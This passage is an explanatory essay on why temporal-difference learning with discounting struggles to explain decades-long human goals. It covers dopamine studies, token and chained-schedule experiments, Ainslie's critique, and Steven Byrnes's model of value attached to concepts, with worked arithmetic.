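# How learned value on abstract goals makes distant outcomes motivating now

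## Why discounted reward does not explain a decades-long project

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can use rewards and penalties to learn which actions to take. Neuroscientists have used its mathematics to describe learning in animals, especially the behaviour of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The theory explains learning over short spans well, such as when a rat learns that a tone precedes a food pellet, but it explains much less well how people work towards outcomes decades away. An 18-year-old who sets out to become a doctor may still be in training at 33, and under the standard theory, a reward that distant should have had no noticeable effect on what she did in her first year.

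Researchers have offered several explanations for why people pursue projects that take decades. Smaller rewards along the way may keep them going, they may value the idea of the goal itself, or they may find it rewarding now to imagine the outcome and the approval it would bring. The same question arises for artificial intelligence, because engineers may one day build a machine that learns as the brain does, and it would matter a good deal whether that machine pursued distant outcomes. The explanations above all address a problem that takes some simple mathematics to state.

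### Reward, value and the discount factor

A primary reward is a reward signal that innate circuitry triggers without prior learning, such as the one that follows sugar on the tongue of a hungry animal. In an AI, the programmed reward function plays this part. Primary rewards are too sparse to guide behaviour from moment to moment, so the agent also needs a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state, plan or thought. The textbook form is

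V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one time step later, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, by which reward loses weight for each step of delay. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, give two reasons for discounting at all: a distant reward is less certain to arrive, and working for it can mean passing up nearer ones. There is a mathematical convenience too, because with γ below 1 an endless stream of rewards adds up to a finite number.

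The size of γ means little unless we know how long a step lasts. A time constant τ is often easier to use, defined by γ = e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the length of a step. A reward keeps about 37% of its weight after a delay of one time constant and about 14% after two.

The standard way to acquire a value function is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects each estimate towards the reward received plus the next estimate. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the rule is

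V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The expression in brackets is the TD error, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error each update corrects. Suppose a tone is followed by a pause and then a pellet worth 1, with α at 0.5, γ at 0.9 and all values starting at zero. On the first trial, the pause gains 0.5 but the tone gains nothing, because the pause still had a value of zero when the tone ended. On the second trial, the tone gains 0.225. With enough trials, the pause settles at 1 and the tone at 0.9.

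Many learning systems use an actor-critic arrangement, in which the actor selects actions and the critic is the value function. The TD error trains both, and an action that turns out better than the critic's estimate becomes more likely next time.

Dopamine neurons fire in brief bursts and dips that resemble the TD error, which is the main reason to treat this account as biology as well as engineering. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) traces the resemblance to the brain's wiring. Stimulating one class of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, changed dopamine activity roughly in line with γV(now) − V(a moment before), with γ below 1. Under long, steady stimulation, the dopamine response levelled off below its baseline, as expected with discounting, because the error is −(1 − γ)V when V is constant. This suggests that discounting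 is built into the circuit. Scientists still dispute whether TD learning is a good description of what dopamine does for behaviour, and showing that a circuit computes a TD error does not establish what an animal will choose.

### An innate part, a learned part, and valence

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two interacting systems, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes for general readers. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and the striatum (which contains the nucleus accumbens), makes up more than nine-tenths of the brain by Byrnes's estimate, and gets its content from experience. The steering subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain specific evolved reflexes and drives. Primary reward comes from the steering subsystem. This makes the puzzle harder, because innate circuits can respond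 to pain or food but presumably can't detect a medical degree, so the degree's appeal must be learned.

Byrnes calls the signal that does the attracting "valence." In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023) he gives the example of a person who thinks of opening the window. If the thought has positive valence, it persists and she may get up and act on it. If the valence is negative, another thought replaces it. Valence is not the same as pleasure. A person who is cold will climb the stairs for a sweater without enjoying the climb, because the thought in her head is about getting the sweater. Innate circuitry can set valence directly, as it does with pain, and in that respect valence is like a reward. It can also reflect what the person expects to happen later, and in that respect it is like a value function. Byrnes defines the term so that people do a thing exactly when the thought of it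 has positive valence, and he says this should feel almost tautological. Saying that a medical student's plan has positive valence therefore doesn't explain why she persists. An explanation has to show how an outcome 15 years away could have made the valence positive.

Byrnes's interest in this question is practical. His series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* is about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. In *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, he expects that it would differ from any known algorithm, but that its safety-relevant features would have much in common with model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns a model of the world and uses it to make choices. If he is right, an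 account of how people come to care about distant outcomes is also a first guess at how such an AI would come to care about them.

### The arithmetic for an outcome 15 years away

With a time step of 0.3 seconds, fifteen years is about 473 million seconds, or 1.6 billion steps. The textbook formula therefore multiplies the reward at the end by γ raised to the power of 1.6 billion.

In many computer simulations, a γ of 0.99 is considered a long horizon. At 0.3 seconds a step, it corresponds to a time constant of 30 seconds, so an outcome 15 years away has practically no weight. A time constant of one day requires γ to be about 0.9999965. Fifteen years is 5,479 days, so the outcome's weight is still only e^(−5,479), or about 10^(−2,380), which is too small for any reward to make up for. With a time constant of a full year, the weight is e^(−15), and the outcome would have to be 3.3 million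 times as good as an immediate reward to match it.

For the outcome to keep half its weight, γ must be within about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1, which corresponds to a time constant of nearly 22 years. A programmer can set γ to such a value, but it is less clear that a circuit of neurons could maintain a quantity that precisely. If γ were twice as far from 1, the outcome would keep only a quarter of its weight.

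### How far credit travels and how much the future counts

The calculation above assumes that the agent knows the outcome is coming, and gives only the weight of that future outcome. It does not show whether the agent could ever have learned that its present actions lead to it. Discussions of long-term motivation often treat these as the same question.

In the example of the tone and the pellet, value moved back by one step per trial. Mohebi and colleagues describe the same process in the simpler of their models, where value spreads backwards along a chain of sub-states between cue and reward. On a chain of 1.6 billion steps, plain TD learning needs 1.6 billion passes before any value reaches the beginning. A person trains as a doctor only once, and each pass takes 15 years, so the full number of passes would take about 24 billion years.

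A common way to speed this up is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states that lets a single reward update many of them together. The model of Mohebi and colleagues includes one with a decay parameter of 0.98. Even without discounting, a trace that shrinks by 2% a step falls to a hundredth of its original size after 228 steps, a little over a minute at 0.3 seconds each. Longer steps also help. If each step were a day, there would be only 5,479 of them, but the weight of the outcome would stay the same because it depends on the delay and the time constant, not on the length of the steps.

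The discounting problem and the learning problem can each occur without the other. An agent that knows exactly what its actions lead to, including that enrolling today leads to a medical career, will still ignore the career if its time constant is one day, because γ discounts rewards the agent foresees just as it discounts rewards it has experienced. An agent with γ equal to 1 and no such knowledge counts a reward in 15 years in full, but doesn't know which of today's actions leads to it. People are closer to the first agent. They can learn from others what doctors do and how to become one, without having had a medical career themselves. This solves much of the learning problem but doesn't change how heavily the reward is discounted.

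Moving γ towards 1 would give distant rewards more weight, but without other changes it would also make the value of any one event harder to learn. Mohebi and colleagues trained rats for 15 days, or 3,600 trials, with tones that predicted a food pellet with a probability of 75%, 25% or 0%. Dopamine responses in the ventral striatum were slow to distinguish the tones. A computer model reproduced this pattern when the researchers gave the component representing that region a time constant of 1,000 seconds, against 10 and 2 seconds for two neighbouring regions. Their explanation is that a long horizon includes the rewards of many later trials, whichever tone has just sounded, so any one tone makes little difference to the total. An agent with a 20-year horizon would have this problem to a much greater degree, because almost everything that happened to it would count towards the value of what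 it did this morning.

### Hyperbolic discounting

People and animals do not in fact discount exponentially when they choose between sooner and later rewards, as Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*. Their choices tend to follow a curve that drops fast at first and then flattens. The usual formula for this hyperbolic discounting is

V = A / (1 + kD)

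where A is the value of the reward if it came at once, D the delay and k a constant that sets how steep the curve is. For small delays it falls at the same rate as an exponential curve with a time constant of 1/k. Far out the two have almost nothing in common.

| Initial rate of loss | Weight at 15 years, exponential | Weight at 15 years, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour | e^(−131,490) | 1/131,491 |
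| 1 per day | e^(−5,479) | 1/5,480 |
| 1 per year | e^(−15), about 1/3,300,000 | 1/16 |

Exponential discounting removes the same fraction of a reward's value at every step, whereas hyperbolic discounting removes a smaller fraction as the delay grows. With k at 1 per day, the hyperbolic formula halves a reward's value when it moves from today to tomorrow, but takes off only about one part in 5,500 when it moves from 15 years to 15 years and a day. The hyperbolic weight at 15 years, 1/5,480, is still small, but a sufficiently important outcome could overcome it, which isn't true of the exponential weight, e^(−5,479). The value of k for people can only be found by measurement.

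The hyperbola gives distant outcomes much more weight, but it does not explain how anyone learns that today's action produces the reward. The formula only gives the value of a known reward at a known delay, and credit that moves back one step per pass would need just as many passes under a hyperbolic curve. The hyperbola also conflicts with the TD rule, which applies one fixed factor, γ, to the estimate for the next state. Under the hyperbolic formula, the factor between neighbouring steps is (1 + k(D − 1))/(1 + kD), which varies with the distance to the reward. For k = 1, it is 1/2 when the reward is one step away and 10/11 when it is ten steps away. A learner that has only the next state's estimate cannot tell which factor to use. With its fixed factor, TD learning arrives at exponential values, so if the brain does TD learning, the hyperbola needs a separate explanation.

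### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

Masset and colleagues propose that the brain runs many exponential discounters at once and that their combination looks hyperbolic. They tested the idea on recordings from single dopamine neurons in the mouse ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain.

In one task, eight mice smelled one of four odours on each trial, and each odour predicted a drop of water after a fixed delay of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. If a neuron's response to the odour reflects the discounted value of the water, its discount factor can be calculated from how the response shrinks as the delay grows. The researchers kept the 50 of 78 neurons that fired enough and could be fitted well enough. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response declined gradually across all four. An exponential curve fitted the individual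 neurons better than a hyperbolic one. This contradicts an earlier study. Masset and colleagues think that study went wrong by using responses to unannounced rewards as its measure at zero delay, since surprise alone makes those responses large. The mean discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

In the other task, 13 mice moved down a virtual-reality corridor and received water 7.35 seconds after the scene began to move. As they approached the reward, firing slowly ramped up in some of the 90 neurons and down in others. A model in which all the neurons share one value function but differ in discount factor reproduced this variety. The discount factors at the 20th, 70th and 90th percentiles were 0.25, 0.56 and 0.88 per second, which correspond to time constants of about 0.7, 1.7 and 7.8 seconds. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the two estimates of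 discount factor correlated moderately (0.45), which suggests that a neuron's discount rate is partly a property of the cell itself. But how eagerly a mouse licked in anticipation of the water did not correlate with its neurons' discounting in either task.

The finding makes a hyperbola out of exponentials plausible, and there is one case in which the sum comes out exactly. Write λ for a unit's rate of loss, 1/τ, and suppose that slow units are the most common and faster ones ever rarer, with density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average weight of a reward at delay D is then

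∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λD) dλ = 1/(1 + kD)

which is the hyperbolic formula. The derivation also shows where the long tail comes from. With k at 1 per day, only about one unit in 5,500 has a time constant above 15 years, yet those few supply nearly two-thirds of the weight that an outcome 15 years away retains. Without very slow units the average soon falls away exponentially like everything else. At a time constant of 7.8 seconds, slower than nine-tenths of the neurons in the corridor task, 15 years is 60 million time constants.

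This does not rule out slower neurons, which may well exist. An experiment whose longest delay is under ten seconds can hardly distinguish a time constant of ten minutes from one of ten hours, because the response to all four odours would be nearly the same. Mohebi and colleagues measured dopamine release in rats with delays of 0.6, 3 and 12 seconds, and found discounting fastest in the dorsolateral striatum and slowest in the ventral striatum. Their delays are too short for much the same reason, and the 1,000 seconds in their model is an assumption they chose to fit the pattern, not a measurement. A neuron with a time constant of 20 years would give a medical career enough weight, but an animal would have at most a few trials in its life to train it by TD learning.

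## Chains of secondary reinforcers and how far they reach

One long-standing explanation for why people work towards a distant outcome is that nearer events take on some of its appeal. A medical student wants to pass Friday's exam because passing leads to the next year of the course, then to a hospital post and eventually to a career. In this account, the exam result is a secondary reinforcer, a stimulus or event that has become rewarding because it predicted primary reward. Psychologists call this process secondary, or conditioned, reinforcement and have studied it in animals since the 1930s.

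### How value moves back along a chain

In the earlier example, TD learning gives a value of 0.9 to the tone that comes before a food pellet. If the rat now finds a lever that turns on the tone, pressing it takes the rat from a state with a value of 0 to one with a value of 0.9. With γ at 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. A positive error strengthens the action that came just before it, even before any food arrives, so the rat learns to press for the tone. Meanwhile, the critic raises the value of being at the lever towards 0.81. A light that regularly comes on before the lever appears can then reach a value of 0.73, and the process can continue backwards, one event at a time.

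Value shrinks at each link because the link takes time and the next event may not happen. If a link lasts time d and the next event happens with probability p, the link passes back a fraction p × e^(−d/τ) of that event's value, where τ is the agent's time constant. If every link passes back 80%, an event five links before the reward has 33% of the reward's value, an event ten links before it has about 11%, and an event twenty links before it has about 1%. If the medical student's path had one link per day, each link would have to pass back 99.987% for her first day to keep half the value of the career.

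Dividing a long wait into links does not reduce exponential discounting, which depends only on the total delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, the links increase the total discount. With k at 1 per year, a person who directly values an outcome 15 years away gives it 1/16 of its full value. If each year's milestone gets its value only from the next milestone, she halves the value 15 times, which leaves 1/32,768. A chain does make learning easier, since an agent can learn the last link first and add earlier ones separately, without repeating the whole sequence each time.

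### Tokens

The best-known experiments on secondary reinforcers used poker chips. A 1947 article in Natural History's *Pick from the Past* describes Wolfe's experiments with chimpanzees at Yale, published in 1936. Each time a chimpanzee lifted the handle of a machine, it could reach in and take one grape. Once the animals had mastered this, Wolfe replaced the grapes with white chips and later let the animals exchange each one for a grape. The chips motivated the animals as well as the grapes had, and the animals lifted heavy loads to earn them. Cowles followed in 1937 with experiments in which chimpanzees learned new tasks for tokens they could exchange for food.

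Later work with chimpanzees fits the idea that tokens take on the value of what they buy. In *Numerical judgments by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a token economy*, Beran, Evans and Hoyle (2011) let four chimpanzees choose between two sets of one to five tokens, each worth one food item, and the animals picked the larger set. In *Token transfer between mother and offspring chimpanzees*, Tanaka and Yamamoto (2009) found that chimpanzees compete for tokens as they do for food, and that young ones sometimes took tokens from their mothers' hands.

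Learning to use tokens does not require an ape's intelligence. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner recalls that he conditioned a rat to behave much as the chimpanzees had, to show that ordinary reward learning was enough. Some writers had taken the chimpanzee's use of chips as a sign of higher mental processes, with the chip serving as a symbol. *Token Reinforcement* (2023), a post on the blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International, traces the research from chimpanzees to rats in the 1960s and 1970s, and lists pigeon experiments among the later studies. Timothy Hackenberg, who ran some of the pigeon experiments, reviewed the field in 2009.

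Tokens also work on people. Hackenberg (2018), in *Token reinforcement*, describes a scheme that Ayllon and Azrin set up for adult psychiatric patients in the 1960s. Patients earned tokens for jobs and self-care, and could exchange them three times a day for rewards such as cigarettes, snacks and passes to leave the site. Schools have since adopted similar schemes, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a review of reward learning in autism and related conditions, cites meta-analyses that report large effects in classrooms. The size of the effect depends partly on what the tokens buy and when pupils can exchange them. The evidence is less solid than those effects suggest. An evaluation against the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US body that grades education research, found too many methodological weaknesses to call token economies a best practice, and only 18 of 96 published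 studies described their procedures fully enough to replicate.

The chimpanzees' eagerness for chips suggests that a link can pass on nearly all of its value, so a 20% loss per link may be an overestimate for a short, reliable exchange. But these chains are very short, since a chip is one exchange away from a grape, and Ayllon and Azrin's patients never had to wait as long as a day.

### Pigeons in longer chains

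Psychologists use chained schedules to test what happens when food is several links away. A pigeon pecks at a key that changes colour each time the bird meets a requirement, such as the first peck after a minute has passed, and only the last colour leads to grain. Kelleher and Gollub (1962), in *A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement*, use such chains to analyse when a stimulus becomes a reinforcer. If every colour rewarded the pecking that produced it, the bird should work steadily from the first colour to the last. Pigeons generally keep working in short chains, but in longer ones they pause for a long time in the first links and sometimes stop altogether, even though they could still earn grain by carrying on.

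Pigeons usually peck more in the early part of the sequence when the key stays the same colour throughout, even though the requirements and the wait for food are the same. TD learning can account for this. A bird that sees only one colour can't tell the first minute from the last, so it learns an average value for that colour over the whole wait. When each link has its own colour, the first one predicts mainly that food is far away. The medical student is like the bird that sees changing colours, because she knows how many years she has left.

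Edmund Fantino proposed in 1969 that a stimulus is reinforcing to the extent that its arrival shortens the expected wait for primary reward, relative to the wait from the start. If the total wait is T and the time left when the stimulus appears is t, the measure is (T − t)/T. In a chain of five one-minute links, the wait has fallen by 20% when the second colour appears and by 80% when the last appears, which fits the way pigeons speed up as food gets closer. By the same measure, a student who finishes the first of 15 years has shortened her wait by 7%.

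### Extinction and Ainslie's argument

Secondary reinforcers lose their value when the reward they predict stops arriving, a process called extinction. The loss starts with the reinforcer closest to the reward and moves backwards, just as the value did. Suppose the experimenter stops delivering pellets in the example of the tone, the pause and the pellet. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the pause falls from 1 to 0.5 on the first trial. The tone stays at 0.9 on that trial because the pause still had its full value when the tone ended. The tone then falls to 0.68 on the second trial, 0.45 on the third and about 0.01 by the tenth.

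George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist who studies impulsive choice, uses extinction to argue against the view that human motivation consists of chains of secondary rewards. In the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, Ainslie (2017) lists only a few innate rewards: food, drink, sexual stimulation, bodily comfort, sleep, relief from pain, the effects of drugs and perhaps some kinds of exercise. Most of what people pursue in modern life is abstract, and individuals or societies have chosen it more or less arbitrarily. For these pursuits to be secondary rewards, long chains of association or deduction would have to connect them to an innate reward. That reward would be so late or so unlikely that the pursuits should have lost most of their power through extinction. Because people still care about them, Ainslie concludes that some reward must come from another source, and he proposes that people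 generate it in imagination.

Ainslie (2017), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, argues that animals can prepare for the distant future without chains of secondary reinforcers. Hoarding, migrating and building dams are instincts that reward the animal immediately. On this view, a squirrel buries nuts because it enjoys burying them, and the winter meal doesn't have to reinforce the burying. Humans have no such instinct for long-term goals like finishing medical school.

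The argument depends partly on what counts as a link. Delay and uncertainty reduce the value passed along a chain, but the number of deductive steps does not matter in itself, because an inference that is certain and immediate loses nothing. This does not undermine Ainslie's conclusion about a career 15 years away, but it weakens the argument as applied to rewards that are abstract yet close to something primary, such as this week's wages.

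### Two experiments with small sums of money

Ainslie supports his argument with two brain-imaging studies in which people responded to delays that made no difference to when they could spend their money. In one, *Now or Later?* (Wittmann, Lovero and colleagues, 2010), 13 healthy volunteers lay in a scanner and chose between smaller immediate sums and larger delayed ones. By Ainslie's account, the sums ran from 1 to 24 cents and the delays from 2 to 64 seconds, and the volunteers received all the money at the end. The value of the sums still fell hyperbolically with delay, and part of the striatum was more active when volunteers chose the immediate sum than the delayed one. Ainslie compares the announcements of money to points in a video game, which players want for their own sake. Boredom may also have played a part, since a person lying in a scanner has reason to dislike a 64-second wait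 regardless of the reward.

Gregorios-Pippas, Tobler and Schultz (2009), in *Short-Term Temporal Discounting of Reward Value in Human Ventral Striatum*, showed 15 people symbols that predicted a picture of a £20 note after 4, 6, 9 or 13.5 seconds. Participants knew they would be paid a percentage of the total straight after the scan, but not that it was 1%, or 20 pence per picture. Outside the scanner, they chose between the delayed £20 and an immediate amount, which the researchers adjusted until participants chose each option equally often. The researchers also ran a version in which longer delays came with shorter breaks between trials, so that a longer delay did not lower the rate of reward. The table gives median results from that version.

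| Delay before the £20 picture | Equivalent immediate amount, seven strongest discounters | Equivalent immediate amount, seven weakest discounters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | £17.03 | £19.38 |
| 6 seconds | £14.84 | £19.22 |
| 9 seconds | £12.03 | £18.44 |
| 13.5 seconds | £6.09 | £18.75 |

The strong discounters were willing to give up about 14 of their 20 pence to see the picture 13.5 seconds sooner. In these people, the ventral striatum's response to a symbol shrank as the delay it predicted grew, while in the other seven it barely changed. Across all 15 people, how steeply they discounted in their choices accounted for about 55% of the variation in how steeply their brain responses fell.

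Ainslie reports that about half the subjects showed no discounting in the striatum. This is accurate for the two groups, but Gregorios-Pippas and colleagues formed the groups by splitting the participants at the median, so each group necessarily held about half of them. Individual discount rates ranged from zero to 0.35 per second, and the researchers warn that the groups were small.

Ainslie takes the split as evidence that the value did not come from a passive process such as secondary reward, but the data allow another reading. If a picture of a banknote has value only because of the money at the end of the session, showing the picture a few seconds earlier or later should make no difference, and for the weak discounters it made almost none. The strong discounters treated the picture as something good in itself, but we would expect this of a secondary reinforcer they have used to buy things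 since childhood, and an hour in a laboratory is little time to unlearn that. The experiment shows that a secondary reinforcer can have an effect out of proportion to the primary reward it predicts on that occasion, but not that the effect would survive if banknotes could no longer buy anything.

### Money, instruction and habits that outlive their purpose

Money may be a special case because it is a generalised reinforcer, which people can exchange for many different rewards. A chip that buys only grapes is worth little to a chimpanzee that has just eaten, but money buys food, warmth, company and medicine, so its owner nearly always wants something it can provide. Each purchase renews money's value, and the chain from wages to a meal has only a couple of links, so extinction doesn't begin. This is a good explanation of why money motivates people when they receive it now. It does little to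 explain the pull of a doctor's salary that is 15 years away, because the student can't spend any of it today.

People also don't need trial and error to build chains. A teacher can tell a student in one sentence that good grades lead to medical school, while a pigeon would need many trials to learn a comparable link. But instruction doesn't change how people discount delayed rewards, and Ainslie's argument already covers chains of deduction. The participants in the banknote experiment also learned from instructions how they would be paid, and the seven strongest discounters still typically gave up more than half of a picture's value to avoid waiting 13.5 seconds.

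In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives become independent of their origins, which he called functional autonomy. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea years after he has retired. If Allport is right, a secondary reinforcer can keep its force without the primary reward behind it, whereas in extinction experiments it loses that force. His idea describes a familiar experience but doesn't explain what keeps the motive going or why some learned motives last while others fade. The sailor may also have found things at sea that he enjoyed directly. And the idea fits an activity that a person has practised for years better than it fits the medical student, who has never worked as a doctor.

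### What a chain can explain

The experiments give good reason to think that chains explain how arbitrary objects such as chips, grades and banknotes become rewarding, and why people often find the early stages of a long task the hardest. They also suggest how rewards along the way can sustain a long project. Suppose that ten links lead to a final reward worth 1, that each of the nine events in between brings a reward of 0.2, such as pay or a teacher's praise, and that each event passes 80% of its value back to the step before it. The starting point is then worth 0.80, of which the final reward supplies only 0.11. Doubling the final reward would raise the total by 13%, while doubling the small rewards would raise it by 87%.

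An agent like this could finish medical school, but the prospect of a medical career would have little influence on it. At 18 it would choose whichever course offered the best rewards in the first few years, and it would switch as soon as something else offered better ones. Some students do choose this way, but others leave a well-paid job to start a long training, and for years they get less money and praise than before.

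## Value attached to an idea instead of a moment

People who give up good pay for long training seem to respond to the career itself, which a chain of smaller rewards doesn't explain. Byrnes's explanation keeps TD learning but attaches value to the ideas a person has in mind, whereas the textbook version treats each moment on the way to a reward as a separate state with its own value. A person can have the same idea in mind at the start of a project and at the end.

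### Why nobody needs ten million holidays

Byrnes illustrates the problem with a holiday planned a month ahead. A month contains about 8.6 million steps of 0.3 seconds, which he rounds to ten million. If credit moved back one step per holiday, a person would need ten million holidays before the prospect of one could motivate her to book it. People plan holidays after only a few, or none, so it might seem that the brain can't be using TD learning.

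Byrnes answers that some of the brain's inputs to TD learning last much longer than 0.3 seconds. One such input is a temporally extended concept, an idea that stays active in the mind from planning to outcome. His example is "I'm getting lunch", which is active when a person boards the bus to a restaurant and still active ten minutes later when she bites into a sandwich. When the food arrives, learning raises the value of whatever is active at that moment, including "I'm getting lunch". The next time she boards the bus with that thought, it already has value. A single lunch can be enough for this, even though the ride lasts 2,000 steps.

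The concept doesn't have to be active the whole time. Someone may think about her holiday while booking a flight, forget it for a week and think of it again while packing. But ordinary TD learning has trouble with interruptions. Byrnes imagines doing maths homework and wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation, when an alarm reminds him of an appointment. The TD rule would adjust the value of the square-root idea according to how he feels about the appointment, even though the two are unrelated. He therefore proposes that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero when something diverts attention. A plan could then keep its value while the person does other things.

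### The value of a thought as a weighted sum

A simple formula shows what this does to delay. Suppose that a thought activates several concepts, each with a strength x between 0 and 1, and that learning has given each concept a weight w. The value of the thought is then

V(thought) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

After each step, the TD rule changes every weight in proportion to how active its concept was:

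wᵢ ← wᵢ + α δ xᵢ

where δ is the TD error. Suppose a woman takes her first seaside holiday, the concept "seaside holiday" starts with a weight of zero, and her first afternoon on the beach brings a reward of 1. With α at 0.5, the weight rises to 0.5. When she later considers going again next summer, the thought activates the same concept and is worth 0.5 at once. No value has to move back through the months in between.

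The delay does not appear in the formula. If two thoughts activate the same concepts equally strongly, they have the same value, whether the holiday starts in a week or in a year. The date matters only if it is one of the activated concepts. If "not until next year" has acquired a weight of −0.2, perhaps because long waits have ended in disappointment, adding it to the thought reduces the value from 0.5 to 0.3. The discount factor, by contrast, reduces the value of every delayed reward whether or not the person thinks about the delay.

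The formula is a simplification, but it fits Byrnes's description of thoughts as made up of parts. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he suggests that each part counts for or against the whole thought, and that the brain tries to replace the bad parts while keeping the good ones. Going to the gym may appeal to someone who thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, but not if she thinks of the gym as loud, cold and smelly, even though the action and the date are the same. Similarly, a medical student may want to revise anatomy when she thinks of it as part of becoming a doctor, and lose interest when she thinks of it as an evening of memorising bones.

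Ignoring when an event will happen can also lead people to misjudge it. Byrnes imagines ordering a cake for next week while he feels sick. He knows he will be well by then, but the thought of eating still puts him off, because his innate circuitry responds to the thought of food based on how his body feels now.

### Override mode and defer-to-predictor mode

Byrnes also proposes a circuit that could learn such values. In it, a short-term predictor learns to predict a supervisory signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. Byrnes places most of these predictors in the striatum and nearby regions. They send their output to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where innate circuitry determines the supervisory signal they receive in return.

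In override mode, the innate circuitry has direct evidence of something good or bad, such as food in the mouth or a stubbed toe, and sends back a signal based on that evidence. In defer-to-predictor mode, it has no such evidence and sends back the predictor's own output. If R is the signal in override mode, the two learning rules are

Override: V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R − V(s) ]

Defer-to-predictor: V(s) ← V(s) + α [ V(s′) − V(s) ]

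The defer-to-predictor rule is the TD rule with no reward and γ equal to 1. If the thought doesn't change, V(s′) equals V(s), so the rule doesn't update the value. If a more valuable thought follows, the earlier thought gains value.

Byrnes applies this to fetching a sweater. He is downstairs and cold, and he thinks of putting on his sweater. He gets no warmer during the 30-second walk upstairs, so nothing causes an override. The predictor's output is positive because thoughts of getting a sweater have led to warmth before. The innate circuitry uses that output as the actual valence, and he keeps walking. Once the sweater is on, warmth causes an override, which corrects the predictor if its estimate was wrong. A predictor that looks only 0.3 seconds ahead can therefore keep someone going for 30 seconds, and could do so for much longer if the concept kept coming to mind and nothing overrode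 its value.

Byrnes suspects that the brain has dozens or hundreds of these circuits, including one for valence and others for reactions such as goosebumps and the release of stress hormones. He calls the circuit a toy model. The real switch probably works more like a weighted average than a choice between two settings. He has worked through the circuit's behaviour only in his head, but he is optimistic that a simulation with suitable settings would behave as he describes.

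### Predicting the next override

In textbook reinforcement learning, value is the discounted sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain's version is closer to a prediction of the next override, however long it takes to arrive. The two definitions match for some tasks, such as the games played by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It received one reward per game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so the next reward was also the total for the game. The definitions differ when there are several rewards. If a plan leads to three rewards of 1, its value is 3 under an undiscounted sum and 1 under Byrnes's rule.

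Byrnes's evidence is informal. When he stubs his toe, the pain sometimes lasts 20 seconds and sometimes 40. A simple sum over time would count the longer pain as twice as bad, but he doesn't think of it that way, and five minutes later he couldn't say which it had been. This resembles the peak-end rule in psychology, which says that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Byrnes admits that a sum could give the same result with a more complicated reward function. The example is also about how people remember pain, which may differ from how they weigh future pain when making a choice.

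Predicting the next override would keep value finite over long horizons without a γ below 1. It would also make single events easier to evaluate than in the long-horizon model of Mohebi and colleagues, because the rewards of later trials would not count.

One objection is that such a predictor should be short-sighted. Byrnes considers a jelly bean that tastes good but will cause a monster to bite off his arm tomorrow. The next override after eating it would be the pleasant taste, but he wouldn't eat it, because thinking about tomorrow would make the plan seem bad. On this view, people take distant consequences into account by thinking about them, so even serious consequences carry no weight if they never come to mind.

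Oddly, the rule also implies that forty years of satisfying work would be worth no more than one year, unless the length of the career was part of the idea.

### From an idle thought to a plan

So far this explains why the idea of an outcome is attractive, but not why anyone would do the tedious things needed to reach it. Byrnes addresses this with the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake covered in marzipan. In the example, he ate his first slice two years ago and liked it much more than predicted. Taste signals reached his brainstem as well as his cortex, and innate circuits in the brainstem reacted strongly. The resulting correction to his predictors gave value to the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta", which can be active when there is no cake nearby.

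He then describes a series of thoughts that all activate this concept but seem increasingly "real": idle musing about the cake, a possible plan to get some, a decision to carry out the plan, and finally a forkful on its way to his mouth. From early childhood, people learn that the most real thoughts often come just before the outcome, and that less real thoughts often come just before more real ones. The predictor can therefore learn that a good plan is worth more than a daydream, whatever the goal. As soon as the cake becomes valuable, so do plans for getting it, with no need to learn each step from experience. When Byrnes moves from musing to planning, valence rises and the plan tends to stay in his mind, but valence falls if he slips back into musing.

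Byrnes does not claim to know what makes a thought more real. How strongly the concept is active may be part of it, but not all, because vividly imagining a slice of cake probably activates the concept of cake more than looking for a cash machine to pay for the ingredients. He suggests that other signals in the cortex distinguish workable plans from fantasies and that the predictor learns to use them, since otherwise fantasy would crowd out planning.

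Delay can also affect value by making an outcome seem less real. If a cake next year seems less real than a cake tomorrow, its concept may be less active, making x smaller in the formula. People would then discount a distant outcome more when they represent it more faintly, so two people facing the same delay could discount the outcome by very different amounts.

### Goals that nobody has rewarded yet

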